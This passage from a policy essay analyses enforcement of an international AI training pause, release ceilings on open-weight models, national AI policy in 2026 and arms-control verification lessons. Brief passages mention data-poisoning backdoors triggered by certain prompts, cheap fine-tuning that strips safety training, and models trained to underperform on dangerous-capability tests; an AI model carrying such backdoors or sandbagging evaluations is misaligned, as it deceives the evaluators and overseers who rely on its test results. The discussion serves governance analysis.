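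Enforcement is harder. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that if inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny doing anything prohibited there. Training across many sites is possible but less efficient, because ordinary internet connections are far slower than those inside a data centre. After one of its researchers simulated the costs, the MIRI team tightened its definition of a cluster. Owners would now have to declare any group of chips that exceeds either the computing capacity of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes.

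MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and requires many more sites. The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has attempted. But the approach is sensible and resembles the American density rule, which also added a second measure to stop buyers from combining many small units.

The new definition affects honest owners too. A laboratory could keep 16 H200s undeclared under the old rule but can keep only nine under the new one, because each has 141 gigabytes of memory. The memory limit also restricts the size of open models that people can run unmonitored.

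Once an evader has to work through many small sites, inspectors depend more on informants. A large operation needs technicians to install and maintain the equipment, and any of them might report it. If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of *n* people reports is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each person independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 5 per cent for five people and over 99 per cent for 500. Real colleagues don't decide independently, since an organiser can choose loyal ones. Baker and colleagues accordingly rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear. They rate interviews the same way because accomplices may lie well.

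Purchase records also matter more. The MIRI draft asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales larger than one H100-equivalent, but does not require them to register every chip. Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to be unaccounted for once owners have declared the larger clusters. If they are wrong and the initial count misses a large stock, records of later sales will not reveal it.

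MIRI concludes that such an operation is unlikely to stay secret. That conclusion is most convincing for a company whose government wants to catch it. A government that ran the operation would control the domestic records and could punish informants, so other countries would have to rely on their intelligence agencies and a limited number of inspections. The argument hardly applies to someone who uses 16 permitted chips to exceed the post-training limit, because doing so requires few colleagues and no suspicious purchases.

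### When cheating pays

Suppose *p* is the chance that others detect and prove a breach, *F* is the cost of the penalty to the evader, and *G* is what the evader gains after expenses. The treaty deters the breach if:

*p* × *F* > *G*

This assumes that evaders keep their gain even if they are caught, which is realistic if they can finish the model and copy its weights. For example, if a secret run would be worth $1 billion to a company and cost $300 million, the gain would be $700 million. With a penalty of $2 billion, the chance of detection would have to exceed 35 per cent to deter the company. If a tighter cluster definition doubled the cost of the run, the gain would fall to $400 million and the threshold to 20 per cent. If the penalty were smaller than the gain, even certain detection would not deter the company.

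Detection also becomes more likely the longer a breach lasts. If others have a 5 per cent chance of discovering it each month, they have a 19 per cent chance over four months and a 71 per cent chance over two years. Rules that force evaders to work slowly therefore strengthen deterrence even if they don't raise the chance of detection in any one month.

A higher cap makes detection easier, because evaders need a larger site. Exceeding a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP with a four-month training run would take about $3 billion worth of chips, compared with $3 million for a cap of 10²⁴.

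The penalty is probably also more credible for a larger violation, which matters because a severe penalty has little effect if nobody expects governments to impose it. The MIRI draft provides for diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions and, if those fail, action to disrupt a project. Governments would find it easier to agree on such measures against a secret project worth billions than against a million-dollar run that the accused country could call a misunderstanding.

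A low cap is easier to break than a high one, but in its early years there is less to gain from breaking it. Breaking a very high cap could produce a model stronger than any before it, which might be enormously valuable. Under the MIRI ban, much stronger models from before the treaty stay in legal use, so a secret new model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would at first be worse than what everyone already has. If efficiency improves threefold to tenfold a year, it would take roughly two to four years of progress for a run of that size to match an old model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

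This does not help the ban on large post-training runs, because post-training starts from the strong old models and can improve them immediately. The chance of detection is also small, since 16 undeclared chips are enough to exceed the limit. The post-training ban is therefore the hardest part of the MIRI draft to enforce through deterrence.

The gain also depends on what a government believes about superintelligence. If its leaders expect it to kill everyone, including them, they gain nothing by building it. If they expect to control it and dominate their rivals, they may decide it is worth any penalty. Other countries would then have to stop the project before it finished, because punishment afterwards would come too late.

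### Whether limits create the evasion

Critics can argue that thresholds create the behaviour regulators then have to police. Nvidia had no reason to make the A800 before the export rule, and the 10,000-ton ceiling on cruisers quickly became the size every navy wanted. A training cap could affect research in a similar way, because it rewards developers who get more ability out of each permitted operation. Unlike a cruiser, a better training method can spread to everyone once published, including people working far below the threshold. This serious drawback is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training.

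Defenders of limits can reply that evasion should be compared with what the evaders would have done without a limit. Without the Washington treaty, the same governments would probably have built cruisers and more battleships too. An article from 1927 in Papers Past reported far fewer cruisers afloat than before the First World War, when Britain alone had 110 and was building 17 more, although Germany's defeat explains part of the decline. Similarly, an AI developer who has to train slowly on scattered chips, at nearly twice the cost, ends up with a smaller model, and gets it later. The cap then achieves part of its purpose even if inspectors never find the project.

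The reply is persuasive when people lose a lot by staying below the line. A 10,000-ton cruiser could not do a battleship's work, but an A800 could do most of what an A100 could. A model newly trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is more like the cruiser today, because the strongest models take hundreds of times more computation, but it will become more like the A800 as training methods improve. Someone adapting an open model already loses very little by staying below the line.

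How much evasion weakens the treaty therefore depends on how fast the parties can revise the rules. Revision is sometimes slow even where no rival can veto a change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its threshold, which dates from 2023, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. The concern there is that the threshold will soon cover too many models, whereas an outdated treaty ban would permit models that are too capable. If training efficiency triples every year, then after a one-year delay like the American one, a run at the limit could achieve what would have taken three times as much compute at the start. After eight years, the time the naval powers needed, it could achieve what would have taken more than 6,500 times as much.

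## What a ceiling on openly released models would change

A person with sixteen permitted chips can give an open model better tools, let it work longer or train it a little further, but most of the model's ability comes from its published weights. Under a training cap, the risk from exempt small-scale use therefore depends heavily on the strongest model anyone can download. Each stronger release permanently raises the capability available to these users, because nobody can recall the copies.

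A release ceiling would limit that level directly by restricting which models a developer may publish. Of the treaty proposals compared earlier, the model locking that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe comes closest to such a ceiling, because a new model would need approval before it could run outside approved machines.

### A cap, a ceiling or both

The table extends two trends on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for three years: closed models' 8-point lead over open ones, and the frontier's rise of about 14 points a year. Scores are relative to today's best closed model, and the training cap is MIRI's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP.

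| Agreement | Best closed model after three years | Best downloadable model after three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | +42 | +34 |
| Training cap alone | About 0 | Up to 0 |
| Release ceiling alone, at today's open level | +42 | −8 |
| Both | About 0 | −8 |

Under the cap alone, closed developers stop at roughly their present level and open models can catch up. MIRI's thresholds are the same for published and unpublished models. The owner of a strong old model, or someone who stole it, could publish it. Open developers could also post-train their existing models on answers from closed ones, and better methods would slowly improve the models that a new run of 10²⁴ FLOP can produce. Eventually, people could download models as capable as any the treaty permits.

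A ceiling added to this strict cap would hold back at most those 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the current pace. It would hold back more if companies have much stronger unreleased models. A ceiling matters far more under a looser cap, such as a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP. If the developer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro doubled its training compute every six months, as frontier developers have done, it would reach that limit in a little over three years, and better methods would improve its models further.

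A release ceiling alone would slow the growth of small-scale misuse of open models, but companies could keep training closed models towards superintelligence. The gap between closed and open models would widen from 8 points to 50 in three years, so the theft of a closed model would do more damage each year.

Some people who want to halt frontier development see no need to restrict open models. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that current open models are not capable enough to start improving themselves, that smaller developers lack the computing power to use them for this, and that the leading companies' internal models are far ahead. danielms works for a company that serves open models, but the argument is a fair reason to deal with frontier models first. It weakens once frontier development stops, because it relies on a gap that open developers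 can then close.

### How the starting date acts as a ceiling

If a treaty exempts existing models, the best open models published by the day it takes effect set a kind of ceiling. For a while, new open models trained under the MIRI ban would be weaker than the best existing ones. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses about a tenth of the compute behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Better methods would make up the difference in about two years if efficiency tripled each year, or in one year if it rose tenfold.

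This accidental ceiling rises as negotiations continue, by 14 points a year if open models keep pace with the frontier. Signing seven months later would therefore raise the level of downloadable models about as much as leaving the release ceiling out of a strict treaty. Negotiators can lower the FLOP limit to account for better training methods, but this doesn't affect models that developers publish during the negotiations.

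In late 2025, MIRI thought AI could plausibly do frontier AI research by itself within a couple of years. A delay long enough for a developer to publish such a model would be especially harmful.

Announcing a date in advance would also encourage developers to publish early, much as the nuclear powers hurried to test before the 150-kiloton limit applied. China avoided this problem when its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026 (商务部, 2026). The ministry invited comments until 15 November, but companies had to register exports of those technologies from the day of the announcement, including exports already under way. Treaty parties could likewise require developers to register releases from the day a ceiling is announced. They could also agree on a release ceiling before a training cap, since checking what developers publish doesn't require inspectors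 in data centres.

### Ways to define the ceiling

Negotiators could define a release ceiling by training compute, test results, a delay behind the frontier, or conditions on how developers train the model. These designs differ in who decides and what can go wrong.

| Basis of the ceiling | Who decides | How to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Treaty parties choose a number | Records of the training run | Better methods and post-training get around it |
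| Tests of dangerous ability | Government institutes or an international body | Attempts to make the model do harm before release | A test can miss an ability |
| Delay behind the frontier | Whoever measures the frontier | Comparison with older closed models | The limit rises with the frontier |
| Conditions, such as filtered data | A body that sets standards | Access to the training data, then tests | Users can put some of the missing knowledge back |

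A compute ceiling is the easiest kind to combine with a training cap, because inspectors would already have the records. Outsiders could count the parameters in published weights, but they couldn't calculate the training compute without knowing how many tokens the developer used. The ceiling would also loosen as training became more efficient. After three years, a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow models that now take 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train if efficiency triples each year, or 10²⁸ FLOP if it rises tenfold each year. A compute ceiling would also barely distinguish GLM-5.2 from the stronger GLM-5.3, because they share a base model.

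Tests come closer to measuring the danger that people care about. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal by Huang Li, a Chinese scholar, for a list of models that nobody may publish. The list would cover any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The second condition is very broad, because most models that are good at programming can find some flaws. GLM-5.3 has already produced working exploits for Firefox. A treaty would have to specify how serious the flaws must be and how much help counts.

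Testers also need time and enough attempts. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, so outside evaluators had eleven days before the upload. The British and American institutes saw it complete one simulated network attack in ten tries. If its true success rate is one in ten, a repeat of the test would have about a 35 per cent chance of recording no successes, and a ceiling based on that result would let the model through. Testers would also have to fine-tune each model to do harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because a developer could otherwise pass by training the model to refuse or to perform badly.

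Modified versions of open models make testing harder. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. No institute could test each of them properly, so evaluators would have to test the original model, allow generously for later improvement, and examine only the derivatives that seem unusually strong.

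A delay rule would let developers publish a model once closed models of the same ability had been available for a fixed time. If *F*(*t*) is the level of the best closed model at time *t* and the delay is *D*, the best open model could reach at most:

*F*(*t* − *D*)

Open models already trail closed ones by four to six months on the general index, so a rule requiring a six-month lag would change little. A twelve-month lag would widen the gap from about 8 points to 14 at the current pace and give defenders at least six more months to prepare. It would not stop open models from improving. Under a strict cap on training, the rule would have no effect after a year, because developers could then release open models as good as the best closed model. The rule would also give developers a new reason to make their models look weak in tests.

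A conditional ceiling would allow strong open models that lack particular dangerous abilities. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a voluntary version from an American developer that has published two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company tests its models for safety and is studying whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. It also asks whether the outside world is ready, and uses staged releases and help for defenders to prepare it. Its rule is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports. This approach would keep more of the benefits of open models than a flat limit, but it would be hard to apply as law because separating out dangerous capabilities is still a research problem and the developer judges the evidence on its own product.

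A treaty could use a compute threshold to determine which models need tests, and use the test results to determine whether the developer publishes the weights at once, publishes them later or keeps them closed. Inspectors would then focus on a few models a month instead of thousands.

### Easy to observe and impossible to undo

A ceiling on released models would be easier to verify than a cap on training. Inspectors may never find a hidden training run, but a developer that wants people to use its open model has to tell them where to get it, and anyone can then download the weights and test them. A company that published a forbidden model would almost certainly be caught, so deterrence would depend on the penalty. But other governments would learn of the breach only after the model was out, and no penalty would remove it from circulation.

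Anonymous leaks are harder to deter. Suppose that each organisation with a model above the ceiling has a 3 per cent chance per year of losing the weights to a thief, an insider or a mistake. If the chances are independent and *n* organisations hold such models, the probability of at least one loss in five years is:

1 − 0.97⁵ⁿ

This is 78 per cent for ten organisations and 37 per cent for three. The 3 per cent figure is only illustrative, and a government that stole a model would probably keep it rather than publish it. Reducing the number of holders still makes a ceiling more secure, but it also means that fewer organisations control the strongest models.

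A country outside the treaty could also ignore the ceiling. Few countries have a developer that can train a model above it, but a single release would give everyone access to such a model. A ceiling without China would achieve very little, because Chinese companies now publish most of the leading open models.

The size of the newest models provides some protection even without a treaty. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Even at half a byte each, its parameters fill 1,400 gigabytes, slightly more than the combined memory of sixteen H100s. A user can move part of the model into ordinary memory, but it then runs much more slowly. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing such models changes little for China's security, because most people lack the computing power to use them at a threatening scale and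 the United States already has stronger ones. This argument is less reassuring for an attack that needs only one copy of the model, and smaller models will reach the same ability later.

### American, Chinese and European policy in 2026

American policy has been stricter with closed models than with open ones. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both off worldwide (Khawam (2026), *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). In August, people familiar with a White House plan for voluntary vetting before release said it would exempt open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).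 China's state news agency reported that exempt models might still face review later if their abilities jumped (新华网 (2026), *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*).

These rules do roughly the opposite of a release ceiling, because a developer can avoid them by publishing its model. According to Cheung and Wang, the government also has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover published ones, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. A future licensing rule might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends free-speech protections in any licensing system.

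The American debate is mostly about where open models come from. In July, officials reportedly considered banning companies from using Chinese ones, but as of mid-October they had imposed only narrower measures, such as limits on government purchases (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy and that the United States had no competitive alternative at the same price and performance. Its first group of recommendations is about building one. If Congress follows that advice, the strongest downloadable model may improve faster.

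China has gone further towards a tiered system, although it continues to encourage open releases. At a roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers of basic models only have to file a notice. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and the most sensitive technology would in principle stay closed. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the same idea to the public. The commerce ministry had also discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Yet at a conference in July, the heads of Chinese AI companies said they felt no government pressure to close their models (Asia Society's *Reporting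 Back from WAIC 2026*).

The October export proposal contains parts of this system. It would prohibit the export of core large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies that wanted to open-source other listed AI technology would get an automatic licence, and anything already public would be exempt (谢 and 黄, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the interim registration within days, and MiniMax's covers some models it has yet to release (财联社, *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心*, 2026). For now the arrangement gives the government advance notice and does not restrict capability, but officials could turn it into a release ceiling by making some licences conditional on tests.

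The European Union bases developers' duties on training compute but does not limit what they may publish. The Commission treats training compute above 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and the AI Act's strictest duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP. Gomes points out that models small enough to run on local machines may fall below 10²⁵, and that removing a model's safeguards takes too little compute to make the person who does it responsible as a provider. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is so close to 10²⁵ that outsiders can't be sure whether it exceeds the threshold.

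### What the developers want

Companies' positions largely follow their business models. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells access to closed models, wrote in July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. In *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says that protectionist bans would not address his main worry, powerful AI in the hands of authoritarian governments. In September, Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3 created a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to developers of both open and closed models, wants the United States to develop more open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

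Chinese developers differ in how openly they release their models. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has published most of its Qwen family but sells access to Qwen 3 Max without releasing the weights. Z.ai kept its flagship closed in 2024 but switched to open releases after DeepSeek's success with R1. Li Zixuan, one of its directors, said that openness brings fame and later income, and that American customers would not trust a Chinese company's online service. A release ceiling would remove much of the advantage of openness, because foreign customers who refuse to send data to a Chinese server could no longer run the company's best model on their own hardware.

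### The case against a ceiling

A release ceiling would concentrate power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing this the clearest argument for open models. The danger is greatest if governments combine a ceiling with a strict cap on training runs. A few companies would own the strongest models from before the treaty, nobody else could train a model as strong, and nobody could openly release one. The treaty would turn those companies' temporary commercial lead into a legal privilege for as long as it lasted. Governments could then decide who benefits. By July 2026, the US government was already dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

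Other countries would depend on those companies and governments. The June shutdown showed that a provider can suddenly cut off foreign customers, even when it doesn't want to. Chinese scholars cited by Cheung and Wang point out that a closed model from a local company keeps data in the country and lets the government supervise it, but that the company can still withdraw it. Only someone with the weights can run a model offline indefinitely. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent, so most other countries could not train a replacement. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen.

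A ceiling would also hold back safety research. Researchers need a model's weights to study its internal workings, and Bengio and colleagues count research, transparency and reproducibility among the main benefits of open models. They add that developers of closed models often adopt techniques first tried on open ones. Models already released would stay available, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only in stronger models, whose weights outside researchers could not study.

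The ceiling would also limit the open models available to defenders such as Hugging Face, which fell back on one in July. A small hospital or a bank with confidential records may be unable to send its files to an outside company.

Some evidence also supports Gomes's warning that restrictions push people towards less visible channels. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent had evidence or suspected that employees used prohibited AI tools. American prosecutors have broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips. Neither example involves a release ceiling, but both suggest that a legal barrier wouldn't stop many people who want capable AI.

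### Graduated ceilings and shared access

These objections are strongest against a low and permanent ceiling. A graduated ceiling would block the release of only those models that fail specific tests, leaving most unaffected, and would rise as defences improve. People could keep every model they have now. Hospitals, ministries and small companies do not need the best model for most of the uses that matter to them, although some cyber defence may require it. The risk, which Wallace and colleagues also raised, is that many small increases in danger add up. A treaty could prevent this by requiring each model to be judged against a fixed level of danger instead of against the last release.

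Shared access to closed models is the other main reply. Gomes expects subsidised, monitored cloud services to keep more users under supervision, though not those who want to avoid it. Shared access doesn't increase the number of organisations that could leak the weights. Vetted defenders could use models stronger than any an attacker can download, and safety researchers could study the weights inside a secure facility. Providers would need to monitor any fine-tuning they allow, since in one experiment fine-tuning on ten examples, costing less than 20 cents, undid a closed model's safety training.

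The June shutdown exposed an obvious weakness in this plan. A country that gives up open models in return for access needs some assurance that the United States or China won't withdraw that access during a dispute. A treaty could forbid such cut-offs, but a government willing to break it could still switch off the service at once. One safeguard would be to keep copies of the models in several countries under joint control, which would spread power but also create more places from which the models could be stolen.

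Open weights let a government keep a model running, but they don't remove dependence entirely, and the government may not know everything the model will do. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions of dollars to replace. The committee also warns that a foreign model may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. This is technically plausible, since Bengio and colleagues report that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model respond to certain prompts as an attacker wishes.

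A training cap would restrict the United States more, since it could otherwise train the largest models, while a ceiling on released models would restrict China more. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. Cheung and Wang argue that publishing models partly makes up for this, because developers around the world improve them and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them. Each government therefore has a reason to propose the limit that mainly affects the other, and an agreement on both might be easier to reach than one on either alone.

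## When a partly verifiable treaty is worth signing

No proposed agreement lets inspectors check everything that could go wrong. A government deciding whether to sign one has to compare the risk the treaty would remove with the burdens and any new dangers it would create.

### What to count and what to ignore

Suppose a government can put every harm on one scale. Let *L* be the risk from large training runs without a treaty, and *c* the share of that risk the treaty removes after allowing for cheating. Let *d* be any rise the treaty causes in the risk from small-scale use, and *K* its other costs. If *R* is the small-scale risk that exists either way, the total is *L* + *R* without the treaty and (1 − *c*)*L* + *R* + *d* + *K* with it. *R* appears in both totals and cancels, so the treaty is worth having if:

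*cL* > *d* + *K*

Many objections to training caps concern *R*. For example, a criminal with sixteen chips could use GLM-5.3 to attack a hospital whether or not governments cap training runs. This risk is a good reason to protect hospitals, but it is not an argument against a cap.

If the treaty itself changes small-scale risk, that risk no longer cancels, and the change belongs in *d*. The treaty could raise the risk through false reassurance. The 1963 test ban reduced fallout, which gave the public less reason to be angry about testing, and an AI treaty could likewise persuade voters and ministers that they had dealt with AI. Governments might also staff the inspectorate with specialists who would otherwise have worked on defences. And a cap rewards developers for getting more capability out of fewer operations, which moves more capable models below the cap. But *d* can also be negative,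 because a strict cap would stop developers from training stronger open models.

Adding the risks together is also misleading if both could cause human extinction, because people killed in an engineered epidemic gain nothing from a treaty that would have prevented a superintelligence later. If *L* and *R* are independent chances of extinction, the benefit of the treaty is *cL*(1 − *R*) instead of *cL*. An *R* of 5 per cent reduces the benefit by only 5 per cent, but an *R* of 50 per cent halves it. Simple addition is close enough for the hacking and fraud that open models make easier today.

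The value of *c* depends heavily on who stays outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a halt by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. The same problem arises among companies. According to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), risk would remain almost as high if a single major developer refused to slow down. So *c* can stay low until the last capable developer joins, and it does not rise in proportion to the number of signatures.

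As for *K*, Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their own draft. People would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. The draft would also create some openings for authoritarian rule, though Scher and colleagues think the present course creates more. None of these can be measured in the same unit as a risk of extinction, so anyone using the rule has to decide how many delayed medicines, for example, are as bad as a 1 per cent chance of disaster. People will disagree about this for moral as well as factual reasons.

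### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. One point equals a 1 per cent chance, over ten years, of the worst catastrophe, or anything a government considers as bad as that chance. Suppose *L* is 10, similar to the roughly 10 per cent chance of extinction from AI that Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts. If the treaty removes 60 per cent of this risk, adds 1 point of small-scale risk and has other drawbacks worth 2 points, then *cL* is 6 and *d* + *K* is 3. The treaty is worth signing because its benefit exceeds its drawbacks by 3 points.

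By this rule, the lowest acceptable value of *c* is (*d* + *K*)/*L*. Here that is 30 per cent, so the treaty could fail to stop up to 70 per cent of the danger from large runs and still be worth having. Someone who puts *L* at 30 points needs *c* to be only 10 per cent, while someone who puts it at 2 needs 150 per cent, which is impossible. The second person should reject even a perfectly verified treaty with the same *d* and *K*. Better inspections cannot settle their disagreement, because it is about *L*.

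The example assumes that *c* stays the same for ten years, but a fixed threshold permits more capable models every year. The next table spreads the same numbers evenly over the decade, so each year has 1 point of risk from large runs and 0.3 points of cost.

| Change in *c* | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Net gain if the treaty ends at the best time | Net gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
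| Stays constant | 60% | 60% | 60% | 3.0 points, after ten years | 3.0 points |
| Falls by a fifth each year | 60% | 38% | 25% | 0.6 points, after four years | −0.3 points |
| Halves each year | 60% | 15% | 4% | 0.3 points, after one year | −1.8 points |

If *c* falls by a fifth each year, a treaty that looked clearly worthwhile does slightly more harm than good over the decade. The parties would have done better to lower the limit in time or to end the treaty after four years. This is a strong argument for regular reviews and an expiry date. Ending a treaty has dangers too, because the parties could then race with more chips than they had when they signed.

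Nobody knows how *c* would change. It need not fall as fast as the computation needed for a given ability, since a model as good as last year's best may not be the dangerous one. The risk may also rise as developers get closer to superintelligence. If so, the later years matter most, and a threshold that is no longer effective by then is worth much less than the table suggests.

The rule also counts a disaster that the treaty delays beyond the ten years as prevented. Over a longer period, that is correct only if people use the delay. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, suggests that companies could use it to make models harder to manipulate and less likely to act against instructions, while legislators decide how to share AI's benefits. If they did none of this, most of the gain would disappear when the treaty ended.

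### What a rival could gain before anyone responds

A treaty can pass this test for the world as a whole and still not be worth signing for one of its members. Each government has its own *K*, and the most important part of it may be the danger that a rival cheats and gets ahead. Wagman (2026) says in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

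American arms-control officials considered a treaty verifiable enough if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond, even if smaller violations went unnoticed. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, explained this standard, called "effective verification", in a December 1987 speech defending the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988) reproduces the speech.

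Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, might have ruled that out, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right on its own territory. But the Soviet Union could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without being noticed, so it could not keep a useful hidden force. However, a newspaper article in the same CIA file reports a dispute in the Pentagon over how many missiles the Soviet Union had, with one group arguing that the treaty let it keep a large secret force.

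Nitze's argument is only partly reassuring about AI. A secret training run produces a finished model that its owner can copy in hours and use without test flights or trained troops. As Daley observes, inspectors who discover a forbidden run only after the model is finished learn of the violation too late to give any warning. Using the model on a large scale would still take many chips, which are easier to find, but even moderate use might matter for AI research or cyberattacks.

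A rough calculation shows how the standard applies to a training cap. Suppose other governments need six months to discover a hidden cluster and three more to stop it. At the per-chip speed used in the MIRI draft, 1,000 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in those nine months. That is 23 times the draft's limit, but only a twentieth of the computation behind a pre-treaty model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which everyone could still use legally. The violation would be serious in law but would probably not change the balance of power. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach nearly half of the older model's computation, and one of 100,000 could reach almost five times as much.

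These margins shrink as training methods improve. If the evader's training efficiency tripled each year, after two years the run on 1,000 chips would be equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the original efficiency, or two-fifths of the compute used to train the older model. Discovering or stopping the cluster sooner would reduce the evader's compute in proportion to the time saved. If governments needed only a month for each, every figure here would fall by more than three-quarters.

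Arms-control history gives little reason to expect a response to a violation within a month. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, a Cold War critique, argued that Soviet violations of earlier treaties were often militarily significant, and that American officials who had detected them could not agree on what to do. Its main examples were a new intercontinental missile and a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. Russia later violated the INF Treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* says the United States considered new missiles of its own and the suspension of other agreements, although several analysts warned that suspension would free Russia from all limits on its nuclear forces. The Trump administration reviewed its options in 2017, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Negotiators of an AI treaty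 could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance how to respond to each kind of breach.

### Enough access to reassure, but not enough to exploit

More inspections could detect cheating sooner, but governments often refuse them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why. In its theory, monitoring has to make cheating risky enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the inspecting side would do better to exploit what it learns than to keep the agreement.

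They derive both requirements from a mathematical model in which one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. Let *q* be the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, *G* the gain from success, *x* the cost of trying and *V* the value of the agreement that the cheater would lose. With future amounts already discounted, a detection chance of *p* deters cheating if:

[*q* + *p*(1 − *q*)] × *V* ≥ *qG* − *x*

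The treaty deters cheating when a cheater's expected loss is at least as large as its expected gain minus the cost of the attempt. The cheater loses *V* if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapon becomes known, or if it fails and the other side detects it. Suppose, for illustration, that *V* is 20, the gain from success *G* is 50, the cost *x* is 1 and the chance of success *q* is 10 per cent. Monitors then need only an 11 per cent chance of detecting an attempt in each period. If better methods double the chance of success to 20 per cent, monitors need a 31 per cent chance. They would need a higher chance still if a government could keep a successful AI model secret, which the theory assumes is impossible for a new weapon.

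Coe and Vaynman conclude that monitoring never has to be perfect if inspections reveal nothing else of value. They also find that small allowances make a treaty easier to monitor. Inspections can be less thorough under a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons than under a total ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less when both sides already have many. Allowing continued use of pre-treaty AI models may make a training cap easier to monitor in the same way.

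The second requirement is harder to satisfy. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to overthrow the government. This kept suspicion alive and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to check on Germany. The great powers did limit large warships, largely because spies could count them without permission. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside.

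Coe and Vaynman chose these cases to test their theory across different periods, so the cases do not show how often secrecy is the main obstacle compared with others, such as domestic politics. But the theory explains much about training caps. Satellites and purchase records can reveal a large data centre without exposing what happens inside it, whereas confirming the size of a run puts more secrets at risk.

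Daley proposes that any monitoring system should be "filterable". Inspectors would receive the answer to a narrow question, such as whether a run stayed below the limit, and the inspected country could check what else they collected. Cryptography can do this for some small tasks. It is still a conjecture that it would work for a whole country's data centres against a government trying to defeat it.

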